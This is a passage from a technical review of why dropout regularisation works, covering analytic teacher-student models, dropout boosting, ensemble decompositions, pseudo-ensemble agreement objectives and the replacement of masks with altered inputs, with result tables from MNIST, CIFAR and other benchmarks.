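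### Training on fresh examples

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, removed the fixed training set. In their model, a teacher network with fixed weights labels random inputs, and random noise is added to the labels. A student network with one hidden layer trains on a new example at each step. It has no training set to memorise, so the risk is that each step follows the noise in its one label. Only the weights into the student's hidden units learn, and its output weights are fixed.

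When the number of inputs is very large, a few quantities are enough to describe training. They measure how strongly each student unit's weights overlap with those of the teacher's units and of the other student units. Mori and Mignacco derived differential equations for these overlaps, including the effect of dropout. The equations are exact in the limit of infinitely many inputs, and a simulation with 50,000 inputs agreed closely with them.

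The simplest case has one teacher unit and two student units. With a learning rate of 1 and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, dropout with p = 0.68 gave a substantially lower error than no dropout. Each student unit's weights are a multiple of the teacher's weights plus a random remainder. Without dropout, both student units train on the same examples with the same error, so their remainders become nearly identical and add up in the output. With dropout, they train together only part of the time. If the student starts from zero weights, the variance of each remainder initially grows in proportion to p and their covariance in proportion to p², so their correlation is p instead of 1. The less similar remainders partly cancel when the output sums the units.

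Each unit also gets fewer updates and aligns less closely with the teacher, but in this example the benefit of the cancellation outweighs this loss. The cancellation is a kind of model averaging within one network, with units in place of subnetworks. Here the units make the same mistakes, which is not quite co-adaptation as Hinton and colleagues described it, where one unit corrects another's mistakes.

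The best drop rate rises with label noise. The formula for early training gives these values for the same small network at a learning rate of 1.

| Standard deviation of the label noise | Best keep probability p | Best drop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

On its own, this pattern fits claim 3 well enough, because the best strength of an ordinary L2 penalty also rises with label noise. The role of the learning rate is harder to reconcile with claim 3. At a learning rate of 0.5, dropout helps this network early in training only if the standard deviation of the label noise is above about 0.49. If the learning rate is tuned together with p, the best choice early in training is no dropout, with a learning rate that falls from 0.75 without label noise to 0.19 at a standard deviation of 1. Like dropout, a lower learning rate makes the student follow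 individual labels less, so the two are alternative remedies for label noise.

Mori and Mignacco also analysed the limit of a small learning rate, in which the update noise vanishes and only the gradient of the averaged loss is left. They looked at a middle stage of training, when the error stays on a plateau. The best p for a student much wider than its teacher is then 11/12, or about 0.92, whatever the label noise, and the gain over no dropout is modest. Label noise matters again once the learning rate is not negligible. For two student units and one teacher unit, the best p is approximately

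0.931 + (learning rate) × (0.023 − 6.445 × label noise variance).

At a learning rate of 0.01 and a variance of 1, that is 0.87. So in this model, most of dropout's protection against label noise comes from its effect on noisy updates, which the penalty leaves out. This may not hold for ordinary training, where the same examples come up many times and a network can memorise them. Mori and Mignacco left that case to future work.

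Their equations also show a drawback of strong dropout. On the plateau, each student unit aligns equally with all the teacher's units. Without dropout this state is unstable, and each student unit eventually specialises in one teacher unit or becomes inactive. If p is below a critical value, the plateau becomes stable and the units never specialise. Whether that hurts depends on the label noise and on how long training runs. At a learning rate of 0.1, little or no dropout was best when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the standard deviation was 1, the unspecialised student with p = 0.7 did better than the specialised one with p = 0.96. When it was 0.7, the student with the lower p did better at first, but the one with the higher p did better later, after its units had specialised.

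Dropout makes the units' errors less alike, but when it is strong enough it also keeps all the units detecting the same mixture of features. This complicates the idea that dropout makes units do different things.

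## Experiments that keep dropout's noise but change what is optimised

Warde-Farley and colleagues designed dropout boosting to test claim 1, that the noise is enough to produce dropout's benefit. Dropout boosting keeps the masks but changes the objective, which separates the two parts of dropout. A formula for the loss that dropout minimises does not show which part makes a network more accurate on new data.

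### The dropout boosting update

Dropout and dropout boosting both draw a random mask at every step and change only the weights of the resulting subnetwork. Dropout changes them to raise the probability that this subnetwork gives to the right answer, while dropout boosting changes them to raise the probability that the whole ensemble of subnetworks gives to it. Dropout boosting is named after boosting, an older method that builds an ensemble one member at a time, with each new member correcting the errors of the existing ones.

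The ensemble's prediction is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions of all N subnetworks, so for the right label y

log p_ens(y) = (1/N) × Σ log p_m(y) − log Z.

Here p_m(y) is the probability that the subnetwork with mask m gives to y, the sum runs over all masks, and Z is the number that makes the ensemble's probabilities add up to 1. Suppose for a moment that each subnetwork has its own weights. The gradient of the sum with respect to the weights of subnetwork m is then (1/N) × ∇ log p_m(y), where ∇ stands for the gradient. Z adds up the geometric means over all possible labels y′, so the gradient of log Z is (1/N) × Σ p_ens(y′) ∇ log p_m(y′). Subtracting one from the other, and leaving out 1/N because it only rescales the learning rate, gives

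change in weights ∝ ∇ log p_m(y) − Σ p_ens(y′) ∇ log p_m(y′).

The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus. The update should be zero once the ensemble gives the right label a probability of 1, because that is a maximum. It is zero with the minus sign, but with the plus sign it would be twice the ordinary dropout update. The plus sign would also pull each subnetwork towards both the label and the ensemble's current prediction, so the trained networks would probably have behaved like dropout networks. They did not, which suggests that the mistake is only in the printed formula.

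The update is simpler for a classifier that uses the softmax function to turn the last layer's totals, one per label, into probabilities. The terms from each subnetwork's own normalisation cancel, and the two procedures differ only in the error they send back through the subnetwork. Dropout computes this error as the label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) minus the subnetwork's prediction, while dropout boosting subtracts the ensemble's prediction instead. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) derives the same error signals for ensembles of separate networks.

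Suppose there are two classes and only two subnetworks, A and B. The normalised geometric mean of their probabilities for the right class is 0.75.

| | Subnetwork A | Subnetwork B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right class | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Error under dropout | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error under dropout boosting | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Dropout corrects the undecided subnetwork five times as strongly as the good one, while boosting corrects both equally. In the toy example with activations 1 and 2 and a target of 3, the subnetworks output 6, 2, 4 and 0. Their average is already 3, so the boosting error is zero under every mask and the weights never change. Dropout keeps changing the weights because each subnetwork's own output misses the target.

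Because the subnetworks share weights, the boosting updates for all the masks add up to the gradient of the ensemble's log-likelihood. Calculating the ensemble's prediction exactly would take far too long, so Warde-Farley and colleagues approximated it with weight scaling. Dropout boosting is therefore close to ordinary training of the scaled full network, with random masks adding noise to each step. The researchers also considered using different masks for the two terms of the update, or averaging over several masks, but got the best results with one mask per step.

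### The comparison on MNIST

Warde-Farley and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of rectified linear units on all ten MNIST digits. They drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, momentum, starting weights, layer widths and caps on the incoming weights. For each combination they trained one network with dropout, one with dropout boosting and one with plain gradient descent, so the three networks differed only in the training rule.

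Dropout consistently beat plain training. Boosting was on average little better than plain training, and often slightly worse. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether gains and losses balance, gave a p-value above 0.7, so there was no evidence of a real difference between boosting and plain training. A few boosted networks came close to very good performance, which the paper tentatively attributes to the added randomness.

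A non-significant test doesn't prove that two methods are equal, but the same 50 combinations were enough to show dropout's advantage clearly. The experiment also used only one easy data set and one type of network, and did not tune the settings separately for boosting. Still, claim 1 is general, and this is a fair counterexample to it, because the networks had exactly dropout's masks and trained about as well as ordinary networks but did not show dropout's benefit.

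Boosting and dropout used the same masks, but their update noise differed. Once the ensemble fits an example, the boosting error is close to zero whatever the mask, so the updates shrink towards zero. Under dropout, the subnetworks still make errors at that point, so the weights keep changing. The experiment therefore does not test whether dropout's update noise helps.

### Why claim 2 survives

Warde-Farley and colleagues reasoned that boosting should do about as well as dropout "if learned noise robustness is the important ingredient". This assumes that a network trained under masks learns to withstand them, but boosting's objective does not reward this, since only the ensemble has to be right.

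Linear regression shows this clearly. Let D be the matrix with the mask on its diagonal. A dropout step on the weights β is proportional to DXᵀ(Y − XDβ), where the masked model's prediction is XDβ. Boosting replaces this with the ensemble's prediction, pXβ, so its step is proportional to

DXᵀ(Y − pXβ).

In terms of the scaled weights b = pβ, the step is proportional to DXᵀ(Y − Xb). This is the linear-regression form of the thinned gradients in very wide networks, and Clara and colleagues call it simplified dropout. Neither paper makes this connection, but it follows directly from the substitution.

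Their proof that this rule converges to the least-squares solution requires that no feature column is a linear combination of the others and that the learning rate is small enough. The average squared distance from that solution shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, so no random fluctuation remains in the limit. In the example with two training rows and p = 0.5, the condition allows a learning rate of up to about 0.056. At 0.05, the proven bound on the average squared distance falls by just under 1% per step, and by more than a factor of 10,000 in 1,000 steps.

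| Training rule | Weights after scaling | Average squared error under the masks |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Dropout boosting | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Dropout (minimum of the averaged loss) | (0.57, 0.71) | 1.86 |

Boosting trains with the same masks as dropout, but the resulting model is no more robust to them than one trained without masks. This result therefore can't show that learned robustness is useless, because boosting produces none in this model.

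The proof does not cover models with more features than examples, where many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Clara and colleagues showed that in some such cases the weights keep a variance of at least (learning rate)² × p(1 − p). Suppose there is a single example with two identical features equal to 1 and a target of 1, and training starts from zero weights with a learning rate of 1. If the first mask leaves on only feature 1, the weights become (1, 0), which fits exactly, and training stops there. If it leaves on only feature 2, they become (0, 1). The masks affect which exact fit training reaches, but by chance and not because the fit is robust. Neural networks often have many exact fits too, so boosting may have more effect in a real network than in the two-row example.

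In the toy network, the two hidden units can produce the correct total of 3 by contributing 1 and 2, or by contributing 100 and −97. Both solutions are equally good under boosting. But the dropout penalty at p = 0.5 is the sum of the squared contributions, which is 5 for the first solution and 19,409 for the second.

The difference between the two objectives can be written exactly. For an ensemble that takes the geometric mean, Webb and colleagues give an identity that they credit to Heskes (1998):

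average loss of the members = loss of the ensemble + average disagreement.

A member's disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ensemble's prediction to the member's, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is never negative. In the example with subnetworks A and B, the average cross-entropy is 0.40, the ensemble's is 0.29, and the average disagreement is 0.11. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this kind of decomposition to a wide range of losses, each with its own way of averaging. For cross-entropy, the right average is the normalised geometric mean, which weight scaling approximates.

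Dropout minimises the left-hand side of the identity, while boosting minimises only the ensemble's loss. Boosting therefore omits the disagreement term, which measures how much the predictions change when masks remove units. On MNIST, the benefit disappeared without this term. This result fits claim 2 quite well but doesn't prove it, because changing the objective also changed the update noise.

### The same change in ensembles of separate networks

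Later researchers made the same change of objective in ensembles of separate networks, which share no weights. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of three to ten networks on ImageNet photographs, either independently, with each member trained on its own loss, or jointly on the loss of the ensemble's prediction. Independent training did better for all eight network designs. With five members of ResNet-18, a common design, accuracy was 68.10% for independent training and 62.74% for joint training. This is surprising at first, because joint training directly optimises the ensemble's prediction, which is what is used at test time.

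They attribute this to learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. Collusion lowers the training loss because the members' errors offset each other, but this offsetting does not generalise to new data. They tested this explanation on four tabular regression tasks. Removing each member's constant offset, which leaves the ensemble's prediction unchanged, typically removed about half of the apparent diversity in jointly trained ensembles. Leaving out some members at test time also raised the error much more after joint training than after independent training. The contributions of 100 and −97 in the toy network offset each other in the same way within a single network, and are an extreme case of co-adaptation.

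Webb and colleagues found that whether independent or joint training works better depends on how powerful the ensemble's members are. They used a loss that moves smoothly from independent to joint training. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, they trained 256 tiny networks with four hidden units each. Independent training gave 16.3% error, while joint training almost matched the 10.2% of a single large network with the same number of weights. With four large networks on CIFAR-100, independent training did better, with 17.8% error against 22.1% for joint training. Some ensembles of intermediate size did best with a mixture of the two.

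In the ensembles of powerful networks, one member came to dominate. This can happen because the ensemble combines its members' probabilities with a geometric mean. If one member gives the right class a probability of 0.99995 and another gives it 0.27, the ensemble's probability is about 0.99. Under joint training, the poor member is trained on an error of only 0.01 instead of its own error of 0.73, so it hardly learns.

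Warde-Farley and colleagues had expected something similar, suggesting that boosting might overfit because the ensemble is very large and its members are "not particularly weak". The results on separate networks support this explanation. They also suggest that dropout boosting might do better than plain training when small networks are trained on a harder task, which the MNIST experiment did not test. However, subnetworks that share weights cannot cancel each other's errors as freely as separate networks can, so these results are only indirect evidence about dropout boosting.

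### Does averaging explain the benefit?

If the noise alone is not enough, dropout's benefit might come from averaging a very large number of subnetworks. Warde-Farley and colleagues describe dropout as "an extremely effective ensemble learning method" and give two kinds of evidence on this.

In tests on seven two-class tasks, the scaled network closely matched the true geometric mean of all 2²⁰ subnetworks. For each task, researchers trained 50 networks with two hidden layers of ten units, masking only the hidden layers. Four of the tasks were to tell pairs of digits apart, two were to tell types of tree cover apart, and one was a synthetic task with just 100 training points. The geometric mean and the ordinary arithmetic mean gave test errors that never differed by more than 0.75 percentage points. So the scaled network behaves like an average of its subnetworks, at least in tiny networks,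 but this doesn't show that the averaging is what makes it accurate.

Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the bounds of dropout*, objected to treating the scaled network as a mere approximation. The identity above implies that the average loss of the subnetworks is at least the loss of their geometric mean. Melis and colleagues proved that it is also at least the loss of their arithmetic mean, and of a family of averages between the two. Training with dropout therefore lowers an upper bound on the losses of many models with the same weights, and does not single out any one average as the model being trained.

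Melis and colleagues then measured cross-entropy on the training text of the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection. It was 2.731 for the full scaled network and 2.878 for the geometric mean of the subnetworks, so the scaled network fits the training data better than the average it supposedly approximates. Drop rates between zero and the training rate gave values in between, and the fit improved steadily as the drop rate fell. They therefore argue that dropout mainly trains the full network, subject to a constraint.

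On held-out data the results are mixed:

| Held-out data | Full scaled network | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| Penn Treebank, next word | 4.110 | 4.093 | 4.080 |

These are cross-entropies, so lower is better. Averaging hurt on the digits and helped on the text. Melis and colleagues traced the gain on text to rare words, to which the arithmetic mean gives somewhat higher probabilities. They got most of the same effect without averaging, by making all the full network's predictions a little less confident after training. These results conflict less than they seem to with the earlier result on weight scaling, because Warde-Farley and colleagues counted wrong answers in networks with 20 hidden units, whereas cross-entropy also depends on how confident a prediction is.

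The other evidence comes from an ensemble without shared weights. Warde-Farley and colleagues took the best of the 50 dropout networks on MNIST, which had 1.06% test error, and trained 360 separate networks with the same settings. Each had its own random starting weights, its own random resampling of the training set, and a single random mask that stayed fixed during training and testing. Averaging the predictions of all 360 with the geometric mean gave 1.66% error. That is 60 more errors on the 10,000 test digits than the dropout network made, and roughly the same as the 160 made by the best standard network without extra tricks.

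This result counts against the simplest model-averaging account. The 360 networks have the same kinds of architecture as dropout's subnetworks, and each was trained to convergence. Training them separately should make their mistakes less alike, which normally makes averaging work better. The number of networks doesn't look like the problem either, since Srivastava and colleagues needed only about 50 random subnetworks to match the scaled network. But the separate networks don't share weights. In dropout, each weight belongs to a huge number of subnetworks, and its value has to suit all of them. This is close to the idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation, which Warde-Farley and colleagues say their result seems to support.

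The comparison is not quite fair, as they point out. They chose settings that performed well with dropout and reused them for the separate networks, because tuning a large ensemble takes a lot of computation. Resampling may also have hurt the separate networks, because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Jeffares and colleagues note that resampling does not help ensembles of neural networks. With better settings and the full training set, the 360 networks might have closed some of the gap.

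Hara, Saitoh and Shouno (2017), in *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning*, got a similar result in a small simulation. A teacher network with two hidden units labelled 1,000 random inputs, and student networks trained on these repeatedly. One student with 100 hidden units and dropout at p = 0.5 had a lower test error than an average of two separate students with 50 units each. An ensemble of two is very small, so the comparison is weak evidence about averaging in general. An L2 penalty with a well-chosen strength did about as well as dropout, but many regularisers perform similarly on simple tasks.

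Weight sharing does not obviously make each subnetwork good by itself. *Ex uno plures* (2021), which splits one network into several smaller ones, reports that individual models sampled through dropout are on average no better than the independently trained members of an ensemble. To address this, it uses fixed, non-overlapping masks, so the subnetworks share no weights and make more varied predictions.

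### Training subnetworks to agree

Dropout boosting kept the masks and removed the pressure on subnetworks to agree. Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, did nearly the reverse. A pseudo-ensemble is a collection of models that come from one parent model by random disturbance, and dropout's subnetworks are their main example. Their objective has two parts:

loss of the full network on the labels + average disagreement between the full network and its subnetworks.

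Training compares only the full network's output with the labels. The masks affect training only through the disagreement between the full network and a masked subnetwork, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full network's prediction to the subnetwork's.

Bachman and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two hidden layers of 800 rectified linear units. Averaged over five random starts, dropout gave 1.05% error and the agreement objective 1.08%, a difference of three test digits. Srivastava and colleagues had reported 1.35% for a network with a cap on its weights but no dropout. Bachman and colleagues concluded that their result "rebuts" the claim that robustness to noise plays only a minor part in dropout's success.

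The two papers are largely compatible. Warde-Farley and colleagues showed that dropout masks bring no gain when the network isn't trained to withstand them. Bachman and colleagues showed that adding this requirement to the ordinary loss restores the gain. The identity for ensembles predicts both outcomes. If the full network stands in for the ensemble, the agreement objective is the ensemble's loss plus the disagreement, and this sum is approximately dropout's averaged loss.

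For logistic regression with masked inputs, Bachman and colleagues proved that the match is exact. Let z be the clean totals for the classes, z̃ the masked ones, and A the function that normalises the probabilities. The divergence is then

Σ p_c (z_c − z̃_c) + A(z̃) − A(z),

where p_c is the full model's probability for class c. Since z̃ averages to z, the sum disappears and the average of A(z̃) − A(z) remains. This is the exact dropout penalty that Wager and colleagues derived. In a network with hidden layers, the masked totals do not average exactly to the clean ones, so the match there depends on how well weight scaling works.

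The agreement objective nearly equals dropout's, so its success on MNIST is not independent evidence about why dropout's loss is a good one to minimise. Bachman and colleagues' experiments with unlabelled data are more informative. Disagreement can be measured without labels, so they trained networks with dropout on a few labelled digits and penalised disagreement on the rest of the 60,000 training images. The table gives the test error in per cent. The figures for the plain network come from earlier work by another group.

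| Labelled digits | Plain network | Dropout | Dropout and agreement on unlabelled digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.81 | 22.89 | 10.79 |
| 600 | 11.44 | 7.59 | 2.44 |
| 1,000 | 10.70 | 5.80 | 2.23 |
| 3,000 | 6.04 | 3.60 | 1.91 |

The last two columns differ only in the agreement term. This term gives the network no information about which digit an image shows, but it cut the error by about a half to two thirds. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that learning to withstand the noise can itself improve accuracy on new data. Wager and colleagues saw the same pattern with film reviews, but the effect here is much larger.

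Several details weaken the link with dropout. The noise included small Gaussian disturbances of the inputs and the units' biases as well as masks. For 600 labels or more, the term compared squashed outputs of two random subnetworks instead of using the divergence. With 100 labels, it also rewarded confident predictions, which can help by itself. Training the network's predictions to agree on tens of thousands of unlabelled images also gave it information that dropout on the labelled images could not. So the experiment shows that robustness to masks can be useful, but not how much of dropout's usual benefit comes from it.

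The effect was also smaller on a harder task. Bachman and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-100 and then adapted it to 120 labelled photographs from other categories. Dropout reached 55.5% accuracy, and adding the agreement term on the original photographs raised this to 57.4%.

### Are robustness and averaging rivals?

The ensemble and noise-robustness accounts of dropout share a training objective, because the average loss of the subnetworks equals the ensemble's loss plus a penalty for sensitivity to dropout's noise. Measuring this loss alone therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts.

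The ensemble and robustness explanations differ on whether disagreement among subnetworks helps. By the identity, if the subnetworks' average loss is fixed, the ensemble does better the more its members disagree, which is why methods such as bagging try to make their members different. If the ensemble's loss is fixed instead, less disagreement means a more robust network. Bachman and colleagues note that their penalty explicitly minimises the diversity that bagging seeks. If the penalty removed all disagreement, every subnetwork would give the same prediction as the full network, and averaging them would gain nothing. Any remaining advantage over ordinary training would have to come from how the penalty had changed the weights.

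Their results with unlabelled digits favour less disagreement, and the 360 separate networks show that having varied masked networks is not enough. Together with the failure of boosting, this makes learned robustness a better explanation than plain averaging for networks of this size on MNIST. But an ensemble can be robust to missing members without being accurate. In the experiment with 256 tiny networks, Webb and colleagues left out random members at test time. Independent training gave the lowest accuracy, though leaving out members hardly reduced it. Joint training was much more accurate but made the ensemble brittle. A loss with 99% of its weight on the joint objective and 1% on the members' own losses kept accuracy high even with more than half of the members missing.

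Two ensembles with the same accuracy differed greatly in robustness, and the less accurate ensemble was robust. The tiny networks were too weak to fit the task well on their own, so overfitting probably did not limit them. Claim 2 concerns cases where overfitting is the limit, and there having to withstand missing units could help.

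## Experiments that move dropout's noise to the inputs

In one version of Claim 3, that training under dropout's noise amounts to something simpler, the simpler thing is noise on the inputs. Bishop's result covers small noise added to the inputs, while dropout's masks mostly act inside the network. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore asked whether changes to the images alone could reproduce what the masks do to the hidden layers. If so, a network could train on changed images with all its units on and get the same benefit as dropout.

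### Altered inputs in place of masks

For each training example x, they draw masks, run the masked network and record the activations in each hidden layer. They then look for an altered input x* that gives nearly the same activations when all units are on. The search is gradient descent on the input values, with the weights held still. In a network with two hidden layers it lowers

λ₁ × ‖full layer 1 at x* − masked layer 1 at x‖² + λ₂ × ‖full layer 2 at x* − masked layer 2 at x‖²,

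where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each layer counts. The network then trains on x* with the label of x and without any masks. Bouthillier and colleagues took 20 search steps per example. They computed new altered inputs at the start of each epoch (one pass through the training set) and alternated between an epoch on the original images and an epoch on the altered ones.

They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which they first compressed to fewer numbers per image. The networks had 2,500 rectified linear units in the first hidden layer and 625, 1,250 or 2,500 in the second. They compared drop rates in all three networks but tested the altered inputs only in the one with 1,250 units in its second layer. The drop rate was 0.2 on the inputs and 0.5 on both hidden layers, and the search for altered inputs used the same rates.

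| Training | MNIST error (%) | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masks on the inputs only | 1.12 | 40.9 |
| Masks on the inputs and hidden layers | 0.95 | 39.0 |
| Altered inputs, all units on | 0.99 | 37.9 |

The altered inputs did about as well as dropout, with four more errors on the 10,000 test digits and 110 fewer on the 10,000 test photographs. With no reported spread across runs, neither difference means much. Masks on the inputs alone gave 13 more errors than the altered inputs on the digits and 300 more on the photographs. Both methods disturb only the inputs, so the kind of disturbance seems to matter. But the comparison used only one drop rate for the input masks, and a better rate might have narrowed the gap.

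The networks were also small and not very accurate. They had an error of 38% on CIFAR-10, while Srivastava and colleagues had already reached 12.61% with dropout in a network designed for images. Bouthillier and colleagues left open how the result scales to large networks and whether it holds for data other than images.

### What an altered input can reproduce

Some masked patterns have no matching input. For example, suppose three hidden units compute x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ from two pixels, with negative results set to zero. The image (1, 1) gives activations of 1, 1 and 2. If the mask removes the third unit, the target is (1, 1, 0), but the third unit must be active whenever the first two are. Gradient descent from the original image ends at (1/3, 1/3), with activations of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The altered input is the same image at a third of its brightness, and the unit that should be off is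 still the most active of the three.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Equivalence between dropout and data augmentation* that a matching input almost surely exists if a layer has at least as many inputs as units. With rectified linear units, the guarantee covers only a single layer. They extended it to several layers by using a different activation function, one that can output any real number. The guarantee doesn't cover the example, which has two inputs and three units, or the MNIST network in the table, where 784 pixels feed 2,500 units. A match may still exist for that network, because units that are off only need a total of zero or less, which many inputs can satisfy.

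Networks with several hidden layers pose a more basic obstacle, which Bouthillier and colleagues pointed out themselves. If x* reproduces the masked first layer exactly, the second layer receives the same input in the full network as in the masked one, so it computes its activations before the second mask is applied. These match the masked activations only if the second mask removes no active unit. For a layer of 1,000 units with 15% active and p = 0.5, the probability of this is 0.5¹⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ (the paper prints 10⁻⁴⁷).

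This rules out an exact match in all layers at once, but not a decent approximation. Bouthillier and colleagues report finding good approximations for two hidden layers, though they give no measure of how good. For deeper networks, they proposed a separate altered input for each hidden layer. The result in the table used one approximate input for the whole network because that was much faster.

Even with a good match, the weight updates differ from dropout's. A weight's update is proportional to the activity that arrives through it. In the example, the pixel value that scales the updates to the first unit's incoming weights is 1 under dropout and 1/3 with the altered input. Dropout does not update the removed unit's weights, but the altered input does, because that unit is still active. It is a little surprising that the test errors were so close.

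Bouthillier and colleagues took this as a sign that preventing co-adaptation may not matter much, since all units are on during training and none ever has to work with another missing. But this doesn't quite follow. The altered inputs come from masked patterns, and to the extent that the match is good, a unit that the mask removed has little or no activation on x*. The other units still have to produce the right answer without it, so altered inputs may discourage co-adaptation in much the same way as masks do. There is also theoretical evidence that relations between units matter. In Mori and Mignacco's model, dropout helped by making the errors of different hidden units less alike.

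### Ordinary noise or a shifting augmentation

Noise in Bishop's sense has a fixed distribution chosen before training, but the distribution of the altered inputs depends on the weights. If the third unit in the example computed x₁ − x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂, it would already be off for the image (1, 1), so the same mask would change nothing and the altered input would be the original image. The same image and mask can therefore give different altered inputs at different points in training.

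Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, describe how this dependence develops as a classifier learns. The title is a psychological term for the way people tell two speech sounds apart more easily when they hear them as different syllables, such as "ba" and "da", than when they hear both as "ba". Similarly, in trained networks, a fixed step in the input changed the hidden layers more near the boundary between two classes than deep inside one. Where the hidden layer responds steeply, a small shift of the input can account for a given disturbance. If an activation is off by 0.1, the matching input shift is 0.05 where the slope is 2, and 1 where the slope is 0.1.

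The altered inputs therefore stay close to the original near a class boundary, where a large shift could move the image into the other class, and spread out inside a class, where a large shift does no harm. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found this pattern in toy problems with one and two inputs. From it they predict that noise in the hidden layers should work better than noise on the inputs alone, which may be too weak inside a class and too strong between classes. They did not measure this, but the prediction fits the table, where altered inputs gave better results than input masks.

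By the same reasoning, when disturbances are small, training on altered inputs gives the same penalty that Camuto and colleagues derived for noise in the hidden layer. For a single hidden unit, a small disturbance ε corresponds to an input shift of ε divided by the unit's slope. The output changes by that shift times the output's slope with respect to the input. By the chain rule, the unit's slope cancels, leaving ε times the output's slope with respect to the hidden unit. Moving the noise to the inputs simplifies nothing, because the input noise depends on the network's current weights.

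The altered inputs are thus better described as a learned augmentation that changes during training. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating a digit slightly, relies on what people know about images. Bouthillier and colleagues present dropout as augmentation without such knowledge, which seems fair, though the network supplies the knowledge as it learns. Their result leaves open whether the altered images would be useful to any other network, because they computed new images every epoch instead of computing them once from a finished network and training a new one on them. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a preliminary discussion of large language models, pairs data augmentation with regularisation of the weights because both smooth the loss. That is a much looser link than a match between hidden layers, since very different methods can smooth a loss.

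If the augmentation depends on what the network has learned, strong noise should help more once the network has a rough idea of the classes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal point to experiments by Morerio and colleagues (2017), in which a drop rate that rose during training beat a fixed one on several image tasks. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also expect dropout to hurt when there are too few examples to learn the classes. Srivastava and colleagues found no gain with 100 or 500 training digits, which partly fits that expectation.

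Bouthillier and colleagues also reasoned that if masks act as augmentation, more varied masks should give more varied data. Their variant, random dropout, draws a new drop rate for each layer and training example from a range such as 0 to 0.5. In networks whose activation function is the positive half of the tanh curve, random dropout lowered the error from 1.02% to 0.91% on MNIST and from 39.61% to 38.42% on CIFAR-10. However, the average drop rate in that range is 0.25, while the comparison network used 0.5 on its hidden layers, so some of the gain may come from milder noise rather than more varied masks.

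Their other argument for augmentation is about sparsity, meaning that only a few units are active for any one input. More noise gave sparser hidden layers, both with dropout masks and with Gaussian noise on the pixels. To find out why, they trained networks with 12 hidden units to classify points on a circle, where each class covered several separate arcs. The more arcs there were, the sparser the hidden layer became. They suggest that noise has the same effect because it creates extra clusters of data for the network to cover. I would call this an analogy, because noise and extra arcs could make a layer sparser for different reasons.

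### Masks on the inputs and masks on the hidden layers

In the 2012 MNIST experiments by Hinton and colleagues, errors fell from 160 to about 130 with masks on the hidden units, and to about 110 when pixel masks were added. This suggests that dropout is not basically input noise. If it were, masking the pixels should give most of the benefit. However, part of the first drop came from the cap on weights and the older network's different training.

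Hinton and colleagues did not report results for pixel masks alone, but the table above includes them. In the network of Bouthillier and colleagues, adding hidden masks to pixel masks lowered the error rate from 1.12% to 0.95%, or 17 fewer errors. The two networks differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But each kind of mask helped when the other was already in use, so on this task neither is a substitute for the other.

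Masking hidden units can also help when no noise is added to the inputs. Hinton and colleagues cut a network's error on ImageNet photographs from 48.6% to 42.4% by dropping half the units in its sixth hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, masking only the last hidden layer cut the error from 16.6% to 15.6%. They also reported that masking all the fully connected hidden layers worked better than masking only one, and that it was often better to keep more than half of the inputs.

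Srivastava and colleagues compared dropout masks in different parts of image networks. These networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and end with fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The table gives test errors in per cent.

| Data set | No dropout | Fully connected layers only | All layers, including the input |
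|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 3.95 | 3.02 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98 | 14.32 | 12.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48 | 41.26 | 37.20 |

On house numbers, about two thirds of the gain came from dropout in the fully connected layers. On the two sets of photographs, about two thirds or more came from extending dropout to the input and convolutional layers. The CIFAR-10 baseline is another group's network, tuned by automatic search, so the gain from the first step there is less certain. The last column adds the input and convolutional masks together, and no experiment in this set separates their effects. For the house numbers, the input got the least noise, with a keep probability of 0.9, compared with 0.75 to 0.5 in the convolutional layers and 0.5 in the fully connected ones.

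Srivastava and colleagues were surprised that masks helped in convolutional layers, which have few weights and should not overfit much. Their explanation is that masks low in the network give the fully connected layers noisy inputs, which keeps those layers from overfitting. This form of the input-noise reading is sensible because every mask adds noise to the inputs of the layers above it, although those inputs, unlike real ones, come from layers that are still learning.

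How well noise works at a given layer seems to depend on the layer's depth and on the task. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and varied the drop rate after the input and after each hidden layer. Deeper layers tolerated more noise, and the best drop rate rose with depth. *Deep Augmentation* (2023) applies dropout at chosen layers in contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same example. This markedly improved contrastive learning but sometimes made results on supervised tasks worse. Disturbing a hidden layer can therefore help with one objective and hurt with another, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes from the noise alone.

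### Image noise on top of dropout

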